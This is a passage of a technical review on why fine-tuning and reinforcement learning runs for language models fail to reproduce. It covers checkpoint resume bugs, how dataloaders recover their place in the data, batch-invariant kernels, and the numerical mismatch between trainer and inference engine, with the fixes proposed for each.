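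*ZOCheck* (2026) describes a bitwise test for zeroth-order fine-tuning, which estimates gradients from forward passes alone. The test computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, from all the weights after every step. Runs with one failure and with three failures matched the uninterrupted run at every step. An exact match is easier to get with this method because it skips the backward pass, which contains the main nondeterministic kernels.

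Saving and loading can be checked bit for bit even when training is nondeterministic, if the check compares only the state itself. In Wen and colleagues' save-and-resume check, each GPU's process records its state right after a save. A new run then loads the checkpoint, and the check compares every process's restored state with the recorded one. Any difference must come from saving or loading, because no training happens in between. The check covers only the parts of the state that its developers thought to include.

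In September and October 2026, Amazon ran this check and others on three training frameworks and five newly released models and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued with a falling loss and no error message. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the tests for stable training. Five of the 61 problems were differences between the saved and the resumed state, all of them silent. They affected the learning-rate schedule, the data position, the optimizer's step count and an embedding table split across GPUs.

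One of the five involved GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model. When the optimizer kept its state in CPU memory to save space on the GPU, it did not restore its step count after a resume. After the resume, the loss was as much as 3.7% away from its value in a run that never stopped. When the developers repeated the run without stopping it, the losses stayed within 0.02% of one another. If the optimizer's running averages were restored correctly, this is the fault that shrinks updates to about a third of their normal size, but the paper doesn't report update sizes.

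A looser test can miss smaller faults of this kind. According to Wen and colleagues, NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge requires a resumed run's loss to stay within 1% of the uninterrupted run's. The GLM fault would have failed that test at its peak, but a fault that changed the loss by 0.5% would pass, despite being 25 times the largest difference between the repeated runs.

These counts don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning runs resume incorrectly. All five models had new or unusual designs, and the developers were looking for problems in code that few people had used yet.

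Hash checks also found a fault in the training runs behind the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The checkpoint code had silently added a number conversion that left one GPU process with β₁ and β₂ in 64-bit precision and the rest in 32-bit. If β₂ is 0.999, this changes the weight given to each new squared gradient by about 0.001%. Every copy of the model should stay identical in data parallelism, but even this small difference made the copies diverge.

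A perfect checkpoint also preserves any corruption that happened before the save, so resuming from it restores the wrong values exactly. Salpekar and colleagues traced one fault to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Faulty hardware had changed them without raising an error.

### Resume bugs in fine-tuning libraries

Some training tools are documented to resume without restoring the full training state. The Trainer restores the optimizer, the schedule and the random generators, but Hugging Face explains that the optimizer starts from scratch if the optimizer and schedule files are missing, which happens when the user has chosen to save only the model. *Using Checkpoints to Support Fault Tolerance Training*, a manual page for verl, a library for reinforcement learning on language models, explains that verl saves the optimizer and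 schedule only if the user lists `optimizer`, and the random generators only if the user lists `extra`. The *rft parameters reference* for Fireworks, a commercial fine-tuning service, warns that starting from weights alone means starting with a fresh optimizer.

Other cases are bugs. *[megatron] fix* (ccilery, 2025), a change merged into verl in October 2025, repaired the loading of optimizer state for one type of checkpoint. So a team that had listed every save option could still have had trouble resuming.

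A bug in Hugging Face's Transformers library made resumed runs replace the user's batch size with the one in the checkpoint, according to the change log entry *Remove unconditional train_batch_size assignment*. If the user had changed the batch size, the program then miscalculated the total number of steps. Many learning rate schedules depend on that total, so the error can also make the rate fall too quickly or too slowly.

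User reports are harder to interpret. *Diverging runs when multiple resume* (maxrousseau, November 2024) reports that runs in Composer, another training library, diverged from the loss curve of an uninterrupted run after repeated resumes. A 2025 forum post, *Loss spike when resuming from FSDP SHARDED_STATE_DICT checkpoint (possible optimizer-state mismatch)*, describes a jump in the loss after resuming from a checkpoint split across GPUs. Resuming from a single-piece checkpoint caused no jump, but that checkpoint took too long to save. The user suspected the optimizer state but had not confirmed it.

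Problems with the saved weights can also change a resumed run. In *Higher loss when resuming training from LLAMA 1B checkpoint*, a user reports a warning that the model's output layer was missing from the checkpoint. The loss was about 0.42 when training stopped and about 0.5 when it resumed. The missing layer should have been harmless, because this model uses the same weights for its input and output layers.

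All three users noticed the problem because the loss looked wrong. Users are less likely to notice a reset step count, because it makes updates smaller, so the loss falls more slowly but doesn't jump. Issue trackers therefore probably underrepresent faults of this kind.

### Effects on safety behaviour

These studies measured loss, perplexity, image accuracy or whether the bits matched. None is a controlled test of how a faulty resume affects refusals, harmfulness or other safety behaviour.

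Oversized updates after a resume increase the influence of the examples that come next, and undersized updates reduce it. If those examples are mostly refusals, the model may learn to refuse too much or too little. A small change in the loss would not rule this out.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could resume a safety fine-tuning run from one checkpoint, once with the complete state and once without the step count, and compare how often the resulting models refuse. They would have to repeat this with several seeds.

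## How does a resumed run find its place in the data?

A run that resumes from a checkpoint has to continue with the examples that would have come next. The dataloader, the part of the program that turns files into batches, determines which examples those are. A single number may not be enough to record its position, because several processes may reorder, group and split the data before a batch reaches a GPU.

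### From file to GPU

Suppose a run trains on separate files of safety data, code and mathematics. For each example, the loader first uses a random generator or a set of counters to pick a source. It might pick safety data 5% of the time. If resuming the run resets the generator or counters, the loader picks sources in a different order than it would have without the interruption. If the checkpoint also lacks the position within each source, the loader starts every source again from its first example.

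Next, the loader shuffles the data. If it can look up any example by number, it shuffles the list of numbers, and the seed, the epoch and the position in the list are enough to resume. Streamed data needs a shuffle buffer instead. The loader fills the buffer with, say, 1,000 examples, picks one at random and replaces it with the next one from the file. When the run stops, the loader has read the examples in the buffer but the model hasn't trained on them. If the checkpoint records only the position in the file, the resumed run skips them.

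Several worker processes usually read and prepare the data in parallel, each with its own random generator. *Stateful dataloader*, a manual page for the Kempner Institute's training code KempnerForge, explains that restoring the main process's generators gives the workers the same seeds as before, but only if the number of workers stays the same.

The workers also prepare batches in advance. In an example from Hugging Face, four workers prepare two batches each, so up to eight batches wait in memory. If the checkpoint records how far the workers have read rather than how many batches the model has trained on, the resumed run skips the waiting batches, which hold up to 800 examples at 100 per batch.

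Many fine-tuning texts are much shorter than the model's maximum sequence length, so the loader may pack several into one sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. While packing, it holds some partly filled sequences. If the resumed run discards them, it loses the texts inside and may also group later texts differently.

Finally, the loader divides the sequences among the GPUs. The division depends on the number of GPUs, which may have changed since the checkpoint.

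### What a wrong restart repeats and misses

A run on 10,000 examples in batches of 100 takes 100 steps to pass through the data once. If it stops after step 60, the model has trained on 6,000 examples. The resumed run restores its step count and trains for the remaining 40 steps, or 4,000 examples.

| Where the loader resumes | Seen once | Seen twice | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the right place | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
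| At the beginning, in the same order | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| At the beginning, with a new shuffle | about 5,200 | about 2,400 | about 2,400 |

With the same order, the run repeats the first 4,000 examples and never reaches the last 4,000. With a new shuffle, it draws 4,000 examples at random, and about 2,400 of them (60%) come from the 6,000 that the model has already seen. The other 1,600 or so are new, so the run misses about 2,400 of the unseen examples.

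Frequent interruptions make this much worse. If the same run stops every 20 steps and always resumes from the beginning of the data in the same order, it trains five times on the first 2,000 examples and never on the other 8,000.

Safety examples are often a small part of the data. If 100 refusals are scattered among the 10,000 examples, a restart with a new shuffle misses about 24 of them and repeats another 24. The number missed varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4, so two runs with the same fault would train on different amounts of safety data.

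The position of the safety data can matter even more. If a developer puts 500 refusals at the end, a restart in the same order trains on none of them. A new shuffle includes about 200, but spreads them over the last 40 steps instead of grouping them at the end. If the 500 refusals come first, a restart in the same order trains on all of them twice, which could make the model refuse too much. None of these faults raises an error, and the training loss may even look slightly better because the model has already seen some of the examples.

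As documented, KempnerForge has this fault. Its dataloader can return its epoch, position and sampler state, and can skip to the right place when they are restored. But the training script, `train.py`, doesn't pass the dataloader to the function that saves the checkpoint, so a resumed run starts again at the first batch of the current epoch. Users can fix this by adding one argument, `dataloader=dataloader`.

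The Kempner Institute says that a few batches repeat as a result, but that the loss is otherwise indistinguishable from that of an uninterrupted run. This description is reasonable if the run stops early in an epoch. In the example above, though, 40 batches would repeat, and if the run ends at a fixed step, it would also miss 40 others.

### Three ways to find the place

The slowest method, and the default in Hugging Face's Trainer, is to load all the earlier batches again and discard them. According to the *Trainer* reference page, setting `ignore_data_skip` turns this off, so the run resumes faster but starts from the beginning of the dataset instead of where it stopped.

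The time saved can amount to hours. In the forum thread *Load from checkpoint not skipping steps*, a user reports that skipping 48,000 steps took five hours. A reply explains that the Trainer only iterates through the batches during that time, and attributes the delay to slow data loading. On a cluster with a five-hour time limit, every attempt to resume that job would have ended before training restarted.

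A second method saves the loader's internal state. PyTorch's *Stateful DataLoader* documentation describes a replacement for the standard loader that can save and restore its state mid-epoch. By default it saves only the number of batches it has delivered and skips ahead on resumption, so it can be just as slow. If the dataset or sampler has its own functions for saving and loading state, the loader uses those instead. A custom shuffle buffer therefore needs its own code to save its contents.

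PyTorch's loader collects the state of all the workers on one GPU, but the training program has to save and restore each GPU's state separately. Even if a run resumes at the right place, saved state can cause it to miss data later. A March 2025 change, *Fix resuming after ds.set_epoch(new_epoch)* (lhoestq), fixed one such bug, which shortened epochs after a mid-epoch resume.

The third method computes the position from a few numbers. The checkpoint described in MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.dataset* contains the epoch, the number of examples used in it, the shuffle seed, and a setting that fixes how the loader partitions the data. The loader can use these to reconstruct the shuffled order and go straight to the next example. Ahmed and Abbas did something similar in their plant disease project, where training had to fit within Kaggle's session limits. They also derived each image's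 random alterations from the seed, the epoch and the image's identifier, so the alterations did not depend on how many random numbers the program had already drawn. At startup, the program compared a fingerprint of the dataset with the expected one. This is useful because position 6,000 refers to a different example if someone has added or removed files.

| Method | What the checkpoint holds | Main weakness |
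|---|---|---|
| Skipping ahead | A count of steps or batches | Takes longer the further the run has progressed |
| Saved loader state | Positions, buffers and generators | Every part of the loader has to save its own state |
| Computed position | A few numbers, such as seed, epoch and examples used | Needs data that the loader can look up by number |

### When the number of GPUs changes

After an interruption, a job may resume on fewer GPUs than before. Whether this reorders the data depends on how the loader divides it. The sampler in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* makes one list of example numbers and gives each of R GPUs every R-th entry. If the total batch size stays the same, the batches are nearly the same for any R. With a total batch size of eight, the first batch contains the first eight entries whether four GPUs take two examples each or two GPUs take four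 each. Batches can differ at the end of the list, where the sampler repeats or drops a few examples so that every GPU gets the same number. With 10,000 examples, it makes no adjustment for 40 GPUs, but for 48 GPUs it repeats 32 examples or drops 16.

The saved position can cause a larger error. KempnerForge's loader calculates how many examples each GPU should skip by multiplying the number of batches it has delivered by the batch size per GPU. Suppose the earlier example ran on four GPUs with 25 examples each and resumes on two. To keep the total at 100 examples per step, each GPU now processes two batches of 25. Each GPU would skip 60 × 25 = 1,500 examples, for a total of 3,000 instead of 6,000. The run would repeat 3,000 examples and miss the last 3,000.

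Streamed data is harder to divide consistently because each GPU often reads its own files. Suppose there are four files, A to D, and batches of four examples. With four GPUs, each batch contains one example from each file. With two GPUs, one might read A and then C while the other reads B and then D, so the early batches contain only A and B. If D holds the safety data, the model gets it in the second half instead of throughout.

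NVIDIA's loader, Megatron Energon, can produce the same batches on a different number of GPUs if the total number of workers stays the same. In an example from NVIDIA's *Reproducible Scaling*, four GPUs with one worker each produce the same batches as one GPU with four workers. The total batch size, the random seeds and the major version of the software also have to stay the same.

Some systems keep training when only part of the cluster fails, so they have to handle the failed GPUs' share of the data. Salpekar and colleagues save the model every 100 steps but write each GPU's data position to a shared file at every step. A recovering group of GPUs copies the current weights from a healthy group, then continues through its own data from where it stopped. Under this scheme, the run trains on each batch exactly once, though some batches come later than planned. By contrast, PyTorch's *Data*,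 a manual page for its fault-tolerance library torchft, calls that library's sampler "inherently lossy". The sampler occasionally drops batches when a group rejoins, and it never uses the examples assigned to a group that stays down. PyTorch warns that this can unbalance small datasets, and fine-tuning datasets are usually small.

### One sequence for any number of machines

A more general remedy is to fix the order of the whole dataset before dividing it among the GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues do this for Open-1B with a loader that turns the data into a single sequence of 4,097-token windows, numbered from 0. Each training step uses the next block of windows, and window m goes to GPU m mod R, where R is the number of GPUs.

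With eight windows per step, 60 steps use windows 0 to 479, and the next step uses 480 to 487. On four GPUs, the first GPU gets windows 480 and 484. On two, it gets 480, 482, 484 and 486. In both cases, the model trains on the same eight windows before the next update. The number of windows per step should be divisible by the number of GPUs, or some GPUs will be idle for part of the step.

Three kinds of random generator determine the sequence. One picks each document's source, such as web text or code, with fixed probabilities. Another shuffles the files within each source, and the last shuffles the documents within each file. Both shuffling generators get their seeds from the run's seed, the source name and the epoch, and the one for documents also uses the file. Donaghy and colleagues convert the source name to a number with a standard hash function because Python's built-in one gives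 different values in different processes. The loader then joins the documents, with a separator after each, and cuts the result into windows.

The saved record is small because the program can recompute both kinds of shuffle. The record contains the number of documents used from each source, the epoch of each source, the state of the generator that picks sources, and the tokens left over from the last cut. It doesn't refer to any particular GPU, so a run can resume from it on any suitable number of GPUs.

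MosaicML's loader also keeps the data order the same regardless of the number of GPUs. *Elastic Determinism* gives the example of a run that starts on 24 GPUs, continues on 16 and finishes on 48. The total batch size has to stay constant and be divisible by each number of GPUs, so a batch of 18 works on 6 or 9 GPUs but not on 7. By default, the loader partitions the data according to the number of machines the run starts on, so anyone repeating a run from the start on a different number of machines has to set the original number explicitly.

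### Packing without losing the order

Packing is simple for Open-1B because its windows can cut a document in two. Supervised fine-tuning often packs whole conversations, which the loader has to fit into the space left in a sequence. Where it puts each conversation depends on the lengths of all the earlier ones, so it can't work out what the sequence at step 60 contains without first processing what came before. Filtering and splitting texts cause the same problem.

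*ZEPHON* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) presents a loader for this case. It splits the data into a fixed number of lanes, which are separate streams with their own packing. Each training step takes the same amount from every lane. With four lanes, two GPUs process two lanes each and four GPUs process one each, but the combined batch is identical. The number of lanes has to be a multiple of the number of GPUs, so users choose it based on the largest cluster they expect to use.

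Within a lane, the loader reads the data in chunks, each a list of perhaps 1,024 pointers to examples. A checkpoint saves the in-flight chunks, which are those with some examples already in the loader but not all delivered to the model. It also records the last item delivered from each lane. After a resume, the loader processes the in-flight chunks again, discards everything up to that item, and continues with new chunks.

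This works only if the packing restarts from the right state. Böther and colleagues give an example with two sequences that hold 10 units each and a stream of texts that are 3 units long. The packer groups the texts differently when both sequences start empty than when one is already half full, and the two groupings never line up again. Zephon therefore empties the packer at regular intervals during normal training, so that a replay can always begin from an empty one. Even in the worst case tested, this increased the share of tokens wasted on padding by less than 0.37 percentage points.

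Each GPU's process tracks the state of only its own lanes, but it may have to take over others if the run resumes on a different number of GPUs. Zephon therefore merges the states from all processes into a single checkpoint that every process can load. Cerebras' *Restartable Dataloaders* describes a similar arrangement for the company's training hardware, where users write the functions that combine the workers' states and divide them again.

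Keeping its output in order and being able to save its position reduced Zephon's maximum loading speed by 16% for text and 22% for data with images, compared with a stripped-down version that could do neither. Training slows down only if the loader then can't keep up with the GPUs. In tests with eight processes, saving took about three seconds and a checkpoint took up about three megabytes, with little growth between step 100 and step 10,000. The first batch arrived 48.5 seconds after a resume at step 100, compared with 44.8 seconds for a new run. Using many lanes lengthens this wait, which reached 403 seconds with 64 lanes per process.

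To measure the effect on the finished model, Böther and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs, with two seeds. With a standard loader, the best and worst scores differed by an average of 0.92 percentage points on one set of tests and 0.56 on another. With Zephon, the differences were 0.06 and 0.007 points.

The Zephon runs were not bit-identical, because the number of GPUs also changes the order in which they add gradients. If rounding had mattered as much here as in Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, identical batches would have helped very little. They helped more than that, which suggests that data order mattered far more than rounding for this language model, though the evidence is only four runs per loader for each seed.

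## Is reinforcement learning more sensitive to small numerical differences?

In reinforcement learning, a rounding difference can also grow through the training data, because the model generates its own examples. A changed example can receive a different reward, which changes the next gradient.

### How one token changes the training data

A typical reinforcement learning run alternates between two programs. The inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is designed to generate text quickly and uses the current weights to write several answers to each prompt. After the answers are scored, the trainer updates the weights and passes them back to the inference engine.

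To choose each token, the engine computes a probability for every possible token and makes a random draw. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the engine picks the first if a draw between 0 and 1 falls below that token's probability. If rounding makes that probability 0.5000 in one run and 0.5001 in another, a draw of 0.50005 gives a different token in each run. This happens once in 10,000 draws on average. But if every token carried this risk, a 5,000-token answer would differ between the runs 39% of the time, and all the text after the first different token could differ too.

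One changed answer can also affect how the run learns from the others. GRPO, a common algorithm, gives each answer an advantage, which in its simplest form is the answer's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. If a changed token makes one of the correct answers wrong, the average falls to 0.375. The three remaining correct answers now have an advantage of 0.625 and the five wrong ones −0.375, so the update weights all eight answers differently.

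A model can give different answers to the same prompt even without random sampling. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and always took the most likely token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the middle of a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

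### Why other prompts in the batch matter

In September 2025, Thinking Machines traced the variation in those 80 answers to a lack of batch invariance. Unordered additions can't explain the variation, because the forward pass of a language model typically contains none. A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for a prompt is bit-for-bit the same whatever else is in the batch. An inference engine batches whatever requests it has at the time, so the batch size varies with traffic. During reinforcement learning, the batch also shrinks as the shorter answers finish.

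In one test, Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums of terms as large as a million. Each calculation gave the same result every time, so repeating just one of them would not have revealed the difference.

The problem affects normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add up many numbers. When a batch has many rows to normalize, each processor can add up whole rows. When there are fewer rows than processors, a fast kernel splits each row among several of them, which regroups the sum. For small matrix multiplications, the library may also split the sums or switch to an instruction that adds in a different order. Using one strategy for every batch size fixes both operations but leaves some processors idle when the batch is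 small. With this fix, Thinking Machines' matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS.

Attention is harder to fix. During generation, each answer has one new query but may have thousands of stored keys, so the kernel often has to split the sum over keys to keep the GPU busy. Ordinary kernels choose the number of parts to fill the GPU. They might split 1,000 keys into four parts of 250 when there are few requests and two parts of 500 when there are many. Thinking Machines instead kept the size of each part constant. With parts of 256 keys, 1,000 keys form three full parts and one of 232, regardless of the number of requests.

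The engine also has to cut long prompts at these boundaries when it reads them in chunks. In an example from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the engine reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time and has two prompts of 6,000 tokens. The first chunk would otherwise contain the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first prompt would determine where the second is cut. LMSYS moved the cuts to multiples of the part size for attention, 2,048 tokens in this example.

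When Thinking Machines used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of its answers were identical. Generating 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds with these kernels instead of 26. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% on longer texts with its own version of the kernels.

Reinforcement learning also needs random sampling, so LMSYS made the noise used to select each token depend on a seed supplied with the request. With deterministic settings in the trainer as well, two Qwen3-8B training runs produced identical curves. The method worked only for models that fit on one or two GPUs and did not cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks.

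### When the trainer and the inference engine disagree

Two runs that match perfectly can still share a numerical mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer. LMSYS made each of these reproducible on its own, but did not make their results match. The engine generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes whole answers at once, usually with different kernels and a different division of work among GPUs. They can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

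Write qₜ for the probability that the inference engine gave to the token at position t, and pₜ for the probability that the trainer computes for the same token after the same text. The probability ratio and its logarithm are

rₜ = pₜ / qₜ

δₜ = log rₜ

If the two programs agree exactly, every rₜ is 1 and every δₜ is 0. The ratio for a whole answer of T tokens is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

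r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T = exp(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)

vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026) reports an average gap of about 0.028 between the two log-probabilities of a token, ignoring sign, for the open model GLM-4.5-Air. The announcement describes this as solid alignment. It corresponds to a ratio of about 1.03 or 0.97 per token. Whether such small gaps matter over a long answer depends on whether they cancel.

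These differences don't cancel completely, because the inference engine more often picks the tokens whose probability it overestimates relative to the trainer. For example, suppose the engine gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the trainer gives each 0.5. Then δ, the trainer's log-probability minus the engine's, is −0.182 for A and 0.223 for B. The engine picks A 60% of the time, so the average δ is 0.6 × (−0.182) + 0.4 × 0.223 = −0.020. The average is negative whenever the two distributions differ.

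*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured this one-sided part during normal training of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and found that it was 7% to 10% of the average size of the gap. The table shows how a gap of 0.028 per token would change the ratio for a whole answer. The middle column assumes that every gap has a random sign, and the last column shows the effect of a constant one-sided part of 10%.

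| Answer length | Typical ratio if signs are random | Ratio from the one-sided part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.3 or 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.4 or 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 tokens | 16 or 0.06 | less than 10⁻¹² |

These figures combine measurements from two models, so they are only illustrative. They show that a 3% gap per token can make the trainer assign an extremely low probability to a long answer.

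Averages also hide occasional large disagreements. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem. The inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", but the trainer gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. Such disagreements can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny difference can send a token to different experts. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that extreme gaps became more common as the inference engine and the trainer routed tokens to different experts in more layers.

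### Why the mismatch biases training

Training is on-policy if the answers come from the same probability distribution that the trainer is updating. The standard policy gradient relies on this. If the inference engine samples from a slightly different distribution, training is off-policy, even if the engine has the latest weights.

In the two-token example, suppose both tokens have an advantage of 1. Training on A then pushes the model towards A by 0.5, and training on B pushes it away from A by 0.5. If the engine picked each token half the time, as the trainer's probabilities imply, the pushes would cancel. But it picks A 60% of the time, which leaves an average push of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 towards A. The update therefore makes A more likely, although A is no better than B. If both tokens had an advantage of −1, the update would make A less likely.

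Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this push the drift. Comparing each answer's reward with the average for its prompt does not remove it. When a partial answer is going well, most continuations have a positive advantage, so the drift pulls the trainer's probabilities towards those of the inference engine, but after a mistake it pushes them away.

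The mismatch between the trainer and the inference engine is also large compared with the effect of one optimizer update. Zhu and colleagues compared tokens about which the model was equally uncertain and found that the median mismatch was 65% to 96% of the median change caused by one update.

### Making the two programs agree

Researchers have tried to remove the mismatch. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the vLLM and TorchTitan teams checked every kernel in the forward pass and used the same ones for training and inference. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a similar system for Megatron, with an explicit list of the execution details that affect rounding. VeXact, the system from the colon example, pairs the trainer with an inference engine that uses the same model code and batch-invariant kernels.

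Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee identical results if the training and inference programs divide the model among different numbers of GPUs. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. The model produced an average of 12 different answers per competition problem with standard kernels and 7.9 with batch-invariant ones.

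Their solution is to add all partial results in one fixed binary tree. With eight partial results, numbered 1 to 8, the program always computes ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8)). One GPU can compute the whole tree. Two GPUs can each compute one half, and four can each compute one pair, without changing any of the additions. All 12 combinations then gave the same answer.

A fixed tree prevents each program from dividing its work in the fastest way. Zhu and colleagues' system, Unimatch, avoids this restriction. Where possible, it has each GPU compute complete results, so no addition across GPUs is needed. Elsewhere, it converts the numbers to integers on a common scale before adding them. With a unit of 0.01, for example, 1.237, 2.514 and 0.008 become 124, 251 and 1, which add up to 376 in any order. Over 300 training steps, the two programs agreed exactly on all 16.6 billion tokens,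 while the standard programs disagreed on 88% of theirs.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, took a simpler approach and replaced bf16 with fp16 in both programs. The spacing between numbers is eight times finer in fp16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.001, compared with 1.008 in bf16. The change made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

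The table compares standard engines with each remedy. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH and DAPO contain harder ones, and AIME is a competition used here as a test.

| Remedy | Model and training task | Standard engines | With the remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernels in vLLM and TorchTitan | Qwen3 1.7B, GSM8K | Lower reward over 100 steps | Higher reward | Training takes 2.4 times as long |
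| Tree-based kernels | Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 60% correct | 73% correct | Generation takes 22% to 63% longer |
| VeXact | Qwen3-30B-A3B, DAPO | AIME reward falls from 0.293 to 0.067 | AIME reward reaches 0.534 | Steps take 7 to 11 times as long |
| fp16 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 1,460 MATH problems | Collapse after peaks of 73% and 84% | 99% correct on the training problems | No loss of speed |
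| Unimatch | Qwen3-30B-A3B, DAPO | 2.2% on AIME after 300 steps | 36.7% on AIME | Steps take 0.98 to 1.04 times as long |

The slowdown for tree-based kernels comes from a separate test on Qwen3-8B, and the slowdown for VeXact comes from Zhu and colleagues' comparison on 64 GPUs. The two peaks in the fp16 row come from different training frameworks.

VeXact provides some of the best evidence that the mismatch itself causes collapse, because its experiments changed only the inference engine. The conclusion held across three seeds on Qwen3-1.7B. Zhu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but their result agrees with VeXact's on the same model with a similar recipe. The two GSM8K comparisons are weaker evidence because neither reports repeated seeds, so part of a gap such as 60% against 73% could be chance.

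The damage may not appear early. Zhu and colleagues' standard and matched runs had nearly the same scores for the first 120 steps. The standard run then started to fall behind and collapsed after step 224. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew 12 to 28 steps before the score changed, so monitoring it can give an early warning.

These runs show that rounding-level differences can ruin a reinforcement learning run, whereas the image classifiers in the rounding experiments ended with nearly equal accuracy. The reinforcement learning runs don't establish how much more sensitive the method is than supervised fine-tuning, because they didn't repeat the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. All of them trained on mathematics, and none measured refusals or harmfulness.

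Matching the trainer and inference engine does not make training repeatable. Unimatch guarantees identical bits only in the forward pass and keeps FlashAttention 3's usual backward pass, so two Unimatch runs could still produce different models. LMSYS's two runs repeated exactly, although its trainer and inference engine were not guaranteed to match.

### Correcting the mismatch instead

The alternative is to let the two programs' probabilities differ and correct the gradient. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each token's contribution by its ratio rₜ. In the two-token example, A's weight is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and B's is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The average push becomes 0.6 × 0.83 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 0, so the drift disappears.

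The weights can become very large. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.1, that token counts 100 times as much as usual. Yu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the gradient's error in a trained mixture-of-experts model, and it was more than 20 times as large with exact weights as without weights. Most programs therefore cap the weight, often at 2 or 3, or ignore tokens with extreme probability ratios. This limits the noise but brings back some of the bias.

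A fixed cap on the ratio of the trainer's probability to the inference engine's mostly affects tokens the model is uncertain about. If the inference engine halves the odds of a token relative to the trainer, the ratio is 1.9 when the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.1, but only 1.01 when that probability is 0.99. Yu and colleagues' method lowers the cap as the trainer's confidence rises, which treats disagreements of the same size more equally. It had the best average score among the methods they tested on three mixture-of-experts models.

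Weights for single tokens also correct only part of the problem, because they adjust the probability of the next token but not of the text before it. Multiplying all the ratios in an answer would correct both, but that product can become extreme in long answers, as the earlier table shows. In Qi and colleagues' bf16 tests, capped weights for single tokens delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A method based on whole answers stayed stable but learned slowly.

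Correction works with existing engines and can be enough without exact matching. When Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model with about 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through without importance weights. Training went smoothly with either the weights or exact matching. In VeXact's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a run that capped the weights and rejected answers with a large total mismatch closely tracked the exactly matched run.

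Correction can also deal with outdated weights, which exact matching cannot. To save time, many large systems generate new answers while the trainer is updating the model, so the inference engine uses older weights. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle, with three runs per method. They found that the numerical mismatch stayed roughly constant, while the gap from outdated weights grew with each update.

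| Method | Accuracy with an 8-bit inference engine | Accuracy with outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the average push that the inference engine's sampling produces, which is 0.1 in the two-token example. Training with up-to-date weights and the standard engine reached 46.5%. Correction therefore almost eliminated the damage from the less precise engine, but none of these methods came close to repairing the damage from outdated weights. A team has to know which problem it has before choosing a correction.

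The case for exact matching is strongest for large mixture-of-experts models. When Zhu and colleagues added capped weights to the standard engines, the collapse came only 20 steps later. Combining four corrections from step 200 onwards avoided the collapse, and the model reached 35.8% on AIME, close to Unimatch's 36.7%. But the combination made each step take 35% to 47% longer and left 27% to 56% of the mismatch. In their tests, Unimatch was faster and exact, though it needs new kernels for each type of operation added and used 21% to 34% more memory in the trainer.

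Qi and colleagues add that correction optimizes the model for the trainer's probabilities, while users get answers from an inference engine. In their tests, the best corrected bf16 run reached 34% on AIME, compared with 39% for fp16. They attribute the gap to optimizing for the trainer instead of the inference engine, although slower learning could also explain part of it.

Approximately matching the trainer's calculations to the inference engine's may not reduce the mismatch in proportion to the effort. Zhu and colleagues changed one number in one of two identical calculations by the smallest possible amount. The resulting differences in the probabilities of later tokens were 69% to 91% as large as those between the standard trainer and inference engine. This does not necessarily contradict the fp16 result. In bf16, later layers can round a tiny difference up to the format's coarse spacing,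 and the finer spacing of fp16 would limit that growth.

### Interrupted rollouts

If a reinforcement learning job stops while the model is generating answers, some of those answers are unfinished. The program can discard them, restart them or continue from the last token.

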